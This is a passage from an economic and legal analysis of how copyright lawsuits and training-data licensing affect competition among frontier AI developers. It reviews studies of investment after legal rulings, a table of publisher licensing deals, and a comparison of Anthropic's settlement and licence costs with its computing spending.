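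Narrower comparisons give better evidence that the ruling had some effect. Investment rose among companies that stored customers' files or hosted their software, but not clearly among sellers of ready-made software, who had less to fear from copyright owners. The effect was also stronger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses beat the market by 1.2% to 1.4% over the two days around the decision. A general boom in cloud computing would not obviously produce this pattern.

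Lerner and Rafert also examined French and German rulings against similar recorders. They estimate that investment in cloud companies fell, relative to the rest of the EU, by $2 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million in Germany. Their data show no venture investment in either country's cloud companies in the years just before the rulings, so it could not have fallen in absolute terms. The estimates mean only that investment grew less in France and Germany than in the rest of the EU.

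The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, states that it commissioned the original study. Its members included Google and Microsoft, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Both companies had an interest in weaker copyright liability.

More venture investment does not necessarily mean less concentration. Lerner and Rafert could not observe what large corporations spent, and the Cablevision ruling protected Amazon's servers as well as a start-up's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still came to dominate cloud infrastructure. A favourable ruling can also attract investors to a business that a later ruling shuts down. The start-up Aereo set up in New York and designed its television streaming service around the Cablevision decision, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014.

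### Venture funding under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was a much broader change. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US number. First funding rounds, which get new companies started, fell by 17.8%. The journal publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), reports a fall of about 31% for companies that relied more on data.

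Foreign investors' deals with European companies fell by 22.2%, while deals by investors from the company's own country fell by 12.1%. Compliance costs alone do not easily explain the gap, because a start-up has to spend the same on compliance wherever its investors are based. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors knew more about how regulators would enforce the law. If so, part of the fall came from uncertainty, which clearer rules could reduce without changing what companies have to do. But foreign investors may also have had better opportunities elsewhere.

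The main doubt is whether the GDPR caused the whole difference, because a boom in American venture capital would look like a decline in Europe. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, reduce this problem by also comparing industries that use a lot of data with those that use less. In the more exposed European industries, they find a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had US investors and no EU ones. This is good evidence that American investors pulled back because of the law, but it does not confirm the 26.1% figure, which covers all investors.

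### Apps and web vendors

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. The German state of Baden-Württemberg funded some of the authors.

The law covered any app that handled EU residents' personal data, wherever its developer was based, so the study had no clean comparison group. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that most of the apps disappeared because Google was clearing out old and low-quality ones for the first time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before enforcement began. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect,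 not much more than it had been losing before.

The Oxford objection is convincing about the apps that left. Google's changes to how it reviewed and ranked apps might also explain some of the fall in new apps. But when Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably reduced entry, but by much less than half.

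*Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) comes closest to measuring concentration directly. It covers the outside vendors that supply more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU residents, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%, according to the published version. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and Google and Facebook gained share. The increase in concentration came mainly from vendors that used personal data, as one would expect if legal risk caused it.

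Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. Much of the initial shock may therefore have been caution while websites waited to see what regulators would do. The study measures how many websites use each vendor, which can differ a good deal from the vendor's share of revenue.

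### Patent suits

Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls*, found that companies that own patents but make no products mostly sue businesses with plenty of cash. These patent owners are about as likely to sue when the cash comes from a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement, which suggests that they choose defendants for their money. Jing notes that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash roughly doubles a company's chance of being sued, and cites the research to support her argument that copyright owners will leave poor AI companies alone.

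The comparison with AI copyright is weaker than it looks. Cohen, Gurun and Kominers found that defendants' cash was not a key driver of suits by companies that make products, such as IBM and Intel. The New York Times and Universal Music are like IBM in that they sell their own products and want to protect them. They may have sued large AI developers because those developers copied the most and have the most users, not only because the developers can pay. Class action lawyers are more like patent trolls, because they usually take their fees out of what they win.

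A post on a University of Akron blog called an early draft of the patent research "deeply flawed" and urged policymakers to ignore it. The draft was revised for years before a journal published it. In a shorter article, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers report that patent trolls' suits reduce research and development by more than 25%, so these suits can slow a rich company's work without putting the company out of business.

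Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2016) found that venture investment in US regions rose with the number of patent suits at first, then fell once suits became very common. The initial rise probably occurred because regions with many technology companies have more of both, not because lawsuits attract investors. For suits by the most frequent litigants, there was no initial rise, and more suits were associated with lower investment throughout.

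US states passed laws against abusive patent demands at different times, which let Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi (2019) compare states with and without them. Employment at small high-tech companies rose by 4.4% after a state passed such a law. The laws mainly concerned letters demanding payment, which cost almost nothing to send and so reach companies too small to be worth suing. The result would therefore be more relevant to AI if copyright owners could make standard demands cheaply.

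### Being sued and being deterred

Patent trolls prefer to sue rich companies, but the threat of litigation also seems to hurt companies with little money. Both findings can be true because a count of lawsuits includes only companies that exist, not start-ups that never found an investor.

Suppose that 100 start-ups would get funding if there were no legal risk, and that ten of them would grow rich. Copyright owners sue only the rich ones, but fear of those lawsuits stops 30 of the start-ups from getting funding. Investors cannot tell in advance which start-ups would succeed, so on average seven rich companies emerge instead of ten. The market loses three strong competitors even though no small company is sued.

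The loss would be smaller if investors could predict which start-ups would succeed and dropped only the weakest. Janßen and colleagues' app data suggest that success is hard to predict. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Google's clear-out makes the size of both falls uncertain, but cautious developers evidently held back some apps that would have succeeded.

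Uncertainty can also deter investors even when the expected cost of a lawsuit is modest, because it gives them a reason to wait. An investor who expects a court to settle the law next year may hold the money until then. In a study that covers only the first few months, this delay will look like lost investment. The delay may do little harm in a stable market, but a would-be AI developer that loses a year has to catch up with rivals that have trained several new models in the meantime.

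### Applying the results to frontier AI

These studies mostly concern investors who put a few million dollars into each of many small companies. In September 2025, the month the terms of the *Bartz* settlement became public, Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round. That was about seven times what all US cloud companies raised from venture investors in the two and a half years after the Cablevision ruling. Axios had already observed in *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* (2023) that venture investors did not seem to care about the copyright suits.

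The app results apply least to frontier AI. An app that earns a few thousand dollars may not be worth the legal fees, but a company spending billions on computing will not leave the market because of them. The findings on foreign investors also suggest a weaker effect at the frontier, because anyone considering a billion-dollar investment can afford a thorough legal opinion and is therefore more like the local investors who stayed in Europe.

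However, the possible losses are also much larger, and there are very few potential entrants. A 26% fall is meaningful as an average across thousands of deals, but if only four companies are trying to reach the frontier, the same deterrent might stop one of them or none, and that difference would matter a great deal for concentration. Anthropic's fundraising does not show whether liability deters entrants either, since investors may overlook legal risk in a leading developer but not in a newcomer with no revenue.

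The vendor study may be the most useful for frontier AI because it concerns customers, whose choices matter whatever the cost of entry. Business customers who doubt that a smaller AI supplier could honour its indemnity may stay with Google, much as websites did in May 2018. If the vendor market is a guide, much of this effect could reverse within months unless courts or regulators sustain the legal pressure.

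Economists could apply the same methods to the AI copyright rulings, but the effects of the two California decisions would be hard to measure because each partly favored developers and partly went against them. Investment figures are also hard to interpret when one $13 billion round can exceed hundreds of ordinary deals combined.

The appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence in September 2026, but any effect on funding would not fully appear until well into 2027. Venture deals typically take six to twelve months to arrange, and US cloud investment did not rise immediately after the Cablevision ruling.

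## Who buys training data, and on what terms

While the fair use lawsuits continue, developers have been buying some of the material they say they are allowed to use for free. Their deals are the best evidence of what licences cost and whether rich buyers are shutting out poorer ones.

### The public deals

Most of the table below comes from running lists kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication, and from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Most of the values come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed. "Live access" means a chatbot can fetch the seller's current material to answer a question, which engineers call retrieval or grounding. "Display" means showing users summaries or extracts. "No" in the last column means the deal is reportedly non-exclusive or the seller has also licensed other AI companies.

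| Buyer | Seller | Date | Reported value | Covers | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Associated Press | July 2023 | Undisclosed | Training | No |
| OpenAI | Axel Springer | Dec. 2023 | About $13m a year | Training, display | No |
| Google | Reddit | Feb. 2024 | About $60m a year | Training, live access | No |
| OpenAI | Reddit | May 2024 | Undisclosed | Live access, display | No |
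| OpenAI | News Corp | May 2024 | Over $250m in five years | Training, display | Unclear |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | Nov. 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Training | No |
| OpenAI | The Washington Post | Apr. 2025 | Undisclosed | Display | No |
| Amazon | The New York Times | May 2025 | $20m–$25m a year | Training, display | No |
| Udio | Universal Music | Oct. 2025 | Undisclosed | Music generation | No |
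| Udio and Suno | Warner Music | Nov. 2025 | Undisclosed | Music generation | No |
| Meta | CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and others | Dec. 2025 | Undisclosed | Live access, display | No |
| Meta | News Corp | Mar. 2026 | Up to $50m a year | Training, live access | No |
| Google | CNN | Oct. 2026 | Undisclosed | Training, AI features | No |
| Anthropic | Associated Press | Nov. 2026 | Undisclosed; deal unconfirmed | Live election results | No |
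| OpenAI | LVMH's media titles; Groupe Figaro | Nov. 2026 | Undisclosed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Condé Nast | Nov. 2026 | Undisclosed | Not stated | No |

The newest deals are the least documented. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast's chief executive told staff about the agreement shortly before he left the company. *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) reports that, according to CNN, Google will pay for material to train AI programs. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) presents Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press as fact, but Everything-PR traces it to a report based on two unnamed sources.

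Nobody knows how many licensing deals there are. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026), a count by the former licensing executive Rob Kelly, had reached 91 by June. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) put the number at about 280 in April. A former Meta deal-maker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, so the public deals may not be representative.

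### Who buys and who is absent

OpenAI made 24 of the 91 deals in Kelly's June count, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Google was late to start paying news publishers, but by October 2026 its pilot scheme covered more than 400 publications. A few smaller AI companies also pay for content. The French developer Mistral licensed the news agency Agence France-Presse's stories for its chatbot, and Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers.

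The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), filed in March in the song-lyrics case against Anthropic, lists the training data deals the four trade groups knew of. Its chart of 15 buyers does not include Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The groups call Anthropic a holdout.

Anthropic may have bought more than the chart shows. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists it among the buyers of scientific material from the publisher Wiley, and a data seller told Kelly that he thinks Anthropic has licensed content privately. Even so, Anthropic reached the frontier without announcing any licence for news, and the Chinese developers, which don't appear in the chart, came close to it. Developers have evidently not needed publishers' licences to build a competitive model, at least while courts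 allow training without them.

If the courts ruled against fair use, Anthropic might start buying training data. The company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026, could afford to do so, unlike many later entrants.

Many publishers license their content to some developers, often the larger ones, and sue others. News Corp has deals with OpenAI, Meta and Apple, and its subsidiaries are suing Perplexity and the browser company Brave. CNN licenses content to Meta and Google and is suing Perplexity, after the two failed to agree on terms. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) notes that The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico had deals with OpenAI, directly or through a parent company, while suing Cohere.

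The New York Times and the publisher of *USA Today* are clear exceptions. The Times licenses its content to Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, while the publisher of *USA Today* licenses its content to Perplexity and is suing OpenAI. Perplexity and Brave may also attract lawsuits because their products answer questions about the news, which makes them closer substitutes for a newspaper. But a small company that cannot afford a publisher's price risks a lawsuit as well as going without the data. News Corp has promised a discount to companies that come forward and a penalty for those that resist, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp* (2026).

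### Training, live access and display

The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell paywalled or live material even if training is fair use. But a developer certain of its fair use defence would have little reason to buy a licence purely for training on articles that anyone can read.

Kelly's figures show a rapid move towards live access. In his June count, 2 of the 12 deals in 2023 included live access or attribution, as did 11 of the 28 in 2024. He projected 34 of 36 for 2026. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he estimates that 40% to 50% of deals now emphasize training, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. Digiday points out that The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI does not mention training, and Le Monde's deal with Perplexity excludes it.

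In perhaps half of the public deals, developers are mainly buying something other than the right to train. This supports Sag's argument that the deals do not establish a general market in training licences. But a developer that pays to display summaries may be buying legal protection as well as access, since Judge Stein has allowed authors' claims over ChatGPT's summaries to proceed. Many contracts also set a single price for training and live access, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is for each.

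The change also affects how developers pay. In Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing*, a lawyer who negotiates such contracts says that per-use fees have become the main part of the price. These fees deter fewer entrants than a lump sum does, because a start-up with few customers pays little.

The largest buyers can still get flat rates. People Inc. describes its contract with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", but the British newspaper group Reach charges Amazon by use. If a flat licence cost $50 million a year, it would come to five cents a user for a company with a billion users and $5 a user for one with ten million. If large developers pay flat fees and small ones pay by use, only the large ones can answer more questions about the news without paying more for licences.

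### Exclusive licences

Economists use the term input foreclosure for shutting rivals out of something they need. An exclusive data licence would be the simplest way to do it. Jing and the FTC both worried about exclusive licences, but these seem to be rare.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas marked three of 24 data deals as exclusive. Two were corporate investments or takeovers, and the third was OpenAI's content licence with News Corp. Yet Meta obtained News Corp's US and UK news for training less than two years into OpenAI's five-year term, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). Any exclusivity in OpenAI's licence must therefore have been narrow or brief. Fortune (2023) reported that Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI was not exclusive.

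An exclusive licence costs more than an ordinary one because the buyer must make up for the publisher's lost sales to other developers. If the publisher could sell ordinary licences to *k* developers at a price of *v* each, exclusivity costs an extra (*k* − 1)*v*. With five potential buyers at $20 million a year each, that is an extra $80 million a year. The purchase makes sense only if the buyer expects to earn at least that much more profit because its rivals lack the archive, even though they can train on other newspapers instead.

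This protection weakens as the market concentrates. With only two potential buyers, the extra cost of exclusivity falls to $20 million. Small entrants are also cheap to exclude, because a publisher gives up little revenue by refusing them. The scarcity of exclusive licences today is therefore weak evidence that they would remain scarce in a market with two or three developers.

Peukert adds that volume discounts, preferential terms and early access can have similar effects without formal exclusivity. Payment in kind may be one example. OpenAI pays part of News Corp's fee in credits for its software, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect such credits to make publishers dependent on the buyer's systems. A start-up's credits would be worth much less to a publisher.

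The most expensive exclusive deal on the list involved labour rather than copyright. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose contractors label and write training data. Google and OpenAI, which had been Scale's customers, moved to reduce their work with it. The purchase did not deprive them of data, because they could buy similar services elsewhere, and the competing supplier Mercor grew to about $450 million in annualised revenue. A data collection with no close substitute would be a greater threat to competition if one company controlled it, and a few developers already own such collections.

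### Data that platforms already hold

People who post on a social network usually grant its owner a broad licence to their posts in the terms of service. Meta trains on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. X, which has the same owner as xAI, has terms that let it train on users' posts. Since June 2025, X's rules have barred outside developers from using those posts to train large models. Reddit instead sells access to its users' posts, and sues companies that it says took them without paying.

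These licences cover only what the user owns, so someone who posts a newspaper article or film clip gives the platform no right to train on it. Privacy law also still applies. But a platform avoids the work of finding millions of owners, which Carrier and Slater consider the main obstacle to licensing. If courts required permission for all training, Meta would already have it for billions of posts.

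YouTube is probably the most valuable collection, because developers of video generators have few alternatives of that size. Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains its models on some YouTube videos. The site's terms bar other companies from downloading videos to train on, though since December 2024 creators have been able to permit it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos despite this restriction. An entrant that did the same now would face greater legal risk, because YouTube creators have sued several companies and copyright owners are also bringing claims over bypassed copy protections.

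Google's 40 million scanned books give it a less certain advantage. The 2015 fair use ruling concerned a search tool, so it does not settle whether Google may train on the books. Judge Alsup approved of Anthropic's scans partly because the company had bought each copy, whereas Google borrowed its books from libraries. Some of the material is also available to everyone, because in June 2025 Harvard released the text of nearly a million books that Google had scanned from its library, almost all of them out of copyright.

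### Google's search crawler

The central issue in Penske's lawsuit against Google is publishers' dependence on Google's search results. Google offers a setting that keeps a site's pages out of training for its Gemini models, but the setting does not control AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google Search. In May 2025 a Google DeepMind executive testified in the US antitrust case over search that Google's search division could train on pages whose owners had opted out of other AI training.

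The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can impose conduct rules on Google because it found in October 2025 that the company has a strategic position in search. The rules it proposed in January 2026 would let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews, and out of training for AI models outside search, without losing their place in ordinary results. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in its AI answers. The proposed rules do not set a price for the material.

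If publishers can withhold their articles, Google may have to pay for them as its rivals do. But a newspaper that opts out alone becomes less visible and barely weakens Google's product. Publishers will also worry about losing readers to competitors that stay in Google's AI answers, so few may opt out unless they act together.

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' material in AI answers in search without appropriate payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also examining YouTube's terms for creators, who must let Google train AI on their videos without payment. YouTube's policies bar competing developers from using the same videos. The Commission is concerned that Google may be giving itself privileged access and putting rival developers at a disadvantage.

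Both authorities are dealing with an advantage that stricter copyright liability could increase. Google can obtain permission to train on web pages by making it a condition of appearing in search results. This would matter less if every developer could train freely on public web pages, but if the law required permission, Google would have a great advantage over developers that have to pay for it. Competition rules may therefore matter more if copyright owners win their cases.

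### Concentration among sellers

Weinberg (2024) argued that early licensing deals gave most of the money to a few media companies, although each contributed only modestly to any model. The reported prices support this. News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta are together worth up to $100 million a year. OpenAI was offering most news organisations $1 million to $5 million in 2024, and two Indian newspaper groups reportedly settled for $3 million and $5 million a year in September 2026. Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* earlier estimated the whole market at $816 million a year, and News Corp's two deals would equal about an eighth of that.

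News Corp's large share of the revenue does not give it the power to keep a developer out of the market. Kelly finds that no seller dominates by number of deals either. Shutterstock has the most, with seven. Sellers are more concentrated in music, as Napster found, and in stock pictures. Getty and Shutterstock, the two best-known sellers of stock pictures, agreed in January 2025 to merge in a deal worth $3.7 billion.

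Having few sellers can sometimes help entrants. A start-up would find it easier to negotiate with three record companies than with 100,000 musicians, even if the three charged more. But if all three refuse, the start-up has no one else to license from. Udio and Suno both obtained licences from Warner only after the major labels had sued them.

Only seven of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. HarperCollins splits the $5,000 it receives for each book equally with the author, and Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its AI revenue. *Private Copyright Reform* (García, 2013) describes a precedent from radio. The broadcaster Clear Channel agreed to pay the record label Big Machine for ordinary radio play, for which it owed nothing, in return for better terms online. García warned that such contracts can bypass the royalties that a statutory licence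 would have paid performers.

### Collective licences

Collective licences let a buyer obtain many owners' works in one transaction, which should help small developers most. Peukert points to licences from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and VG WORT in Germany. Both societies began by adding AI rights to the licences they sell to ordinary businesses. These rights let a drug company use journal articles in an internal AI tool, but not to train a public chatbot. The Copyright Clearance Center announced a separate licence for external use in 2025. Until licences of that kind cover far more material, collective licensing will help companies that use AI more than those that want to reach the frontier.

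News publishers have also tried revenue sharing and payment based on use. About 2,200 members of the News/Media Alliance can opt into a non-exclusive licence with Bria, which splits the revenue equally with them. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine, also promises publishers half of its revenue, though Kelly said in September 2026 that as far as he knew it had not yet paid them. In November Yahoo became the first buyer under a collective scheme that bases payment on how an AI product uses and credits each article (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

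Revenue sharing spares a start-up a large upfront payment, but half is a very high share. In Salop's model, if every firm paid out 50% of its revenue, the number of firms would fall from ten to about seven, whereas the 2.5% fee considered earlier barely reduced it. A company whose main product is licensed news might accept such terms, but a general-purpose developer, for which news is one of many inputs, could not.

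The New York Times has also joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers seeking common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Standard contracts would save a small developer much of the cost of negotiation. They could also help publishers hold out together for higher prices.

### Licensing at the scale of the internet

All these schemes cover identifiable publishers with large catalogues. Sag argues that collective licensing like ASCAP's for music would not work for training language models, for technical and economic reasons. ASCAP can divide its fees by how often people play each song, whereas a language model learns from its whole training set at once. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who want data markets to develop, accept that tracing a model's output back to millions of sources is computationally intractable.

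Pricing is also a problem. HarperCollins's $5,000 is about five cents a token for a book of 100,000 tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate the supply of public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $750 billion at that rate. If a developer instead paid $1 billion for all of it, the owner of a 1,000-token web page would receive less than seven cents, and finding and paying that owner would cost far more.

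Anthropic submitted an economist's opinion that a competitive market in licences for frontier training data would be "impracticable". Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data*, replies that developers were soon signing such licences anyway. Barcott's own books were in the pirated Books3 collection, and he has signed up to license his work. The trade groups in the song-lyrics case also say the market is flourishing, and cite an estimate that AI training data brought in $2.62 billion in 2024. But their chart of deals does not separate training from live access, and some of the deals cover only live access.

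The *Bartz* settlement is better evidence that large-scale payment can work. Owners claimed payment for nearly all the books, at about $3,000 per book. But each book had a standard identifying number and a copyright registration, and nothing comparable exists for forum posts, personal websites or most other web content.

Both sides may therefore be right about different material. Books, newspapers, music and stock pictures have identifiable owners and established sellers, while most web pages have neither. If a court required licences only where a market already exists, developers could use the rest without one. The licences they did need could still be expensive. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year licence for the 482,000 books in *Bartz* would cost $2.4 billion, and one for seven million books would cost $35 billion.

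The trade groups also told Judge Lee that licensing lowers barriers to entry, because it gives developers lawful access to good data without the threat of a lawsuit. That is true if developers would otherwise need permission and have nobody to get it from. But a licence costs more than using the data for free, so an entrant benefits only if legal certainty is worth more to it than the fee.

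## Legal costs compared with the other costs of a frontier model

A licence bill in the billions of dollars would keep new companies out of most industries. Frontier AI may be an exception, because its developers already spend so much on computing. Anthropic is the best test case because it has made the largest copyright payment so far and published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

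### One incumbent's bills

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement therefore cost about as much as one month of computing and infrastructure.

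The settlement was a much heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in September 2025. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay was about a third of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). It also lost more than $8 billion on its operations that year (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). It could afford the settlement because investors had just given it $13 billion and it could pay in instalments. A year later, its revenue was $16.8 billion in a single quarter, or about $1.5 billion every eight days (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). Its share sale then raised $81.3 billion and made the final instalment due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed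 to authors*, 2026).

Future computing costs are far larger. By November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The settlement is less than 0.2% of the total. This comparison understates the settlement's relative size a little, because the commitments run for many years and much of the computing will serve customers rather than train models.

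Licences would be affordable too, at least for the material that sellers now offer. One estimate put the whole market for AI content licences at $816 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion. At the price Microsoft paid HarperCollins, the 482,000 books in *Bartz* would cost $800 million a year, also about 1%. Data would become a major cost only if a developer had to license on a much larger scale. Seven million books would cost $11.7 billion a year, or 14% of revenue and about two-thirds of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026.

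In the free-entry model, the number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of fixed costs. Adding $800 million to fixed costs of $18 billion a year therefore reduces the number of firms by about 2%, and adding $11.7 billion reduces it by 22%. These figures treat all of Anthropic's computing as a fixed cost. The computing that serves customers grows with sales, so the true fixed cost is lower and the effect of licences somewhat greater.

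In its prospectus, Anthropic defends training as fair use but warns investors that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright law applies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). Music publishers have filed a second suit over more than 20,000 songs, which they say may be the largest US copyright case that is not a class action, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The maximum award for 20,000 works is $3 billion. Anthropic held $131 billion before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it could lose several cases of that size and keep operating.

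### The same bill for an entrant

Most challengers have had much less money. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) lists how much several independent developers had raised by March 2024. The table compares the *Bartz* payment with some of those sums and some later ones.

| Developer | Money | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | $435 million raised by March 2024 | 345% |
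| Mistral | $553 million raised by March 2024 | 271% |
| Aleph Alpha | $641 million raised by March 2024 | 234% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion raised by March 2024 | 30% |
| Cohere | $500 million raised in 2025 | 300% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion raised in one round in 2026 | 2.3% |
| Anthropic | $131 billion held in October 2026 | 1.1% |

Relative to each company's recent funding round, a $1.5 billion payment is about 130 times larger for Cohere than for Anthropic. The ratio is similar for valuations. The payment is more than a fifth of Cohere's valuation of nearly $7 billion and less than 0.2% of Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion.

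Cohere's actual exposure may be much smaller, because the news publishers suing it listed only about 4,000 articles in their complaint. Statutory damages for that many works range from $3 million to $600 million. A settlement at the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 a work would cost $12 million, which Cohere could easily pay. The maximum is more than Cohere raised in 2025, and the publishers did not claim their list was complete.

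Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026. It still held $131 billion, so it had reached the frontier on roughly $10 billion of investors' money, plus whatever its customers had paid. A new company would start without those customers and would be trying to match better models, so $10 billion is probably a low estimate of what an entrant would need. For an entrant that could raise that much, a *Bartz*-sized payment would be 15% of its funds.

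### Is data a barrier to entry?

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that frontier AI tends to concentrate because fixed costs are high, data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and the first successful company gains an advantage in finding customers. They concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, but expected intense competition among weaker models.

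OpenAI was well ahead when they wrote. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed its GPT-4, according to Abbott and Marar, and as of December 2026 three companies lead, with several others not far behind. High fixed costs have limited the frontier to a handful of companies, but not to one. The three scarce inputs have also not mattered equally. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67% of the cost, staff for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. The breakdown did not include data, which developers had mostly taken for free.

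In a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, Abbott (a former general counsel of the FTC) and Marar argue that data is not currently a barrier to entry. A developer can scrape the web, use open collections, or buy from brokers and publishers, who gain by selling to small companies as well as large ones. They say good algorithms have often beaten larger stores of data. They treat data as a capital cost, which is not a barrier where investors will fund promising companies. They would call data a barrier only if it kept companies out and some remedy would leave consumers better off.

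Two parts of this argument depend on how the lawsuits are decided. Scraping is a cheap source of data only while courts allow developers to train on what they scrape. Abbott and Marar also limit their point about capital costs to markets without high levels of uncertainty, a condition that hardly holds when the same books could cost $50 or $150,000 each. Their paper is better read as an argument that data is not a barrier if the copyright rule favours developers.

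They also overstate how competitive the market was, because a model that passed GPT-4 in late 2024 was beating one from March 2023, and the leaders had released better models since. Abbott and Marar give chatbot market shares for January 2025 of 59.5% for ChatGPT, 14.3% for Microsoft's Copilot and 13.5% for Google's Gemini. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl index above 3,900, more than twice the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market. But these figures give no reason to think that data caused the concentration, since Google had more data than OpenAI and a much smaller share.

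### Paying for the labour

All these bills would be far smaller than the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel, in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), estimated that cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that even at very low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

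The sums are so large because models are trained on so much text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If writers produced 1,000 tokens an hour and earned $4 an hour, paying them to write that much would cost $60 billion.

If every developer had to pay even ten times its other fixed costs for data, the free-entry model would leave fewer than a third as many firms. Courts are unlikely to order payments that large. People wrote most of the text for reasons other than training models, and many developers can train on the same page, so they could share the cost of producing it. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that writers deserve payment, and it is much more useful for that purpose than as a forecast of what developers will owe.

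### Models trained on open text

A developer could avoid copyright liability by training only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for anyone to use. In June 2025, Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents and computer code. They left out sources whose licences they doubted, because websites often attach open licences to work they do not own.

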